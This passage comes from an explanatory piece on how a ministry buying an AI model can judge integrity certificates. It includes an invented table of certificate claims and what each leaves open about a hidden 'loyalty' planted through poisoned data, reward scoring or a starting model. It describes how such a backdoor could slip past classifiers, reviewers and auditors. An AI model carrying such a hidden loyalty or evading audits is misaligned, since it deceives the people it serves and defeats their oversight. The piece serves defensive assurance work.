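A ministry that wants to put these protections in a contract may have to write many of the terms itself. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for AI integrity that defines security levels or gives developers concrete guidance. They recommend that the US standards agency NIST create voluntary frameworks, and they call for research into how data suppliers could give buyers credible assurance, such as by keeping records of everyone who has handled the data.

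In the meantime, a buyer has to work out what each claim in a certificate means. A fairly thorough certificate for the ministry's model might contain these lines, all of them invented:

| Line in the certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Integrity verified." | Nothing beyond the more specific lines | Whether "integrity" means an unchanged file or a model with no planted loyalty |
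| "The server's security chip signed the hash of the loaded weights, which matches the final hash of Run 12." | The server loaded the approved file, if the chip is trustworthy | How the weights behave |
| "An outside verifier re-ran 1,000 of the run's 40,000 steps and found no mismatch." | Widespread false reporting is very unlikely | A change to a single step, which this sample would include only 2.5% of the time, and anything harmful in the declared run |
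| "Run 12 started from another company's published weights." | Which model the developer started from, if the record includes its hash | Whether that model already had a loyalty |
| "A classifier flagged 100 of 1,000,000 documents sampled from one billion. Reviewers read all 100 and found none malicious." | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3,000 malicious documents of a kind that the classifier and reviewers would recognise | Smaller numbers of such documents, and any number of a kind they would miss |
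| "Two reviewers outside the training team approved the reward definitions." | Who took responsibility for the scoring | Whether they tested for favouritism or noticed it |
| "The chip also signed the hash of the system prompt." | Which prompt the server loaded | What the prompt contains, unless the ministry can read it |
| "Auditors with the weights and training data found no secret loyalty. In a prior test, they found 17 of 20 planted loyalties." | Some evidence against loyalties similar to those in the test | Other kinds of loyalty, and how often the auditors accuse a clean model |

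Every line could be true of the model that favours the deputy minister. The engineer's briefings might pass both the classifier and the reviewers who read what it flagged, the reward definitions could be fair, and the auditors could have missed a loyalty that appears only in disputes over money.

The ministry should therefore ask for things that aren't in the certificate. The contract could require the developer to keep the data, weights and change logs for several years, give an independent investigator access to them if there is a dispute, and issue a new certificate whenever the weights or system prompt change. It could also require the developer to obtain training records for the starting model or state plainly that it has none.

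An accurate summary for the official who signs the contract would be:

The supplier has provided strong evidence that the model we are using came from the recorded training run, though the checks could have missed a small undeclared change. This evidence does not rule out a hidden loyalty, which could have come from the recorded data, scoring or instructions, or from the model the supplier started with. Independent auditors looked for a hidden loyalty and found none. In an earlier test, they had found 17 of 20 planted loyalties. Their result makes a loyalty like the planted ones less likely, but it is weaker evidence against kinds they did not test.
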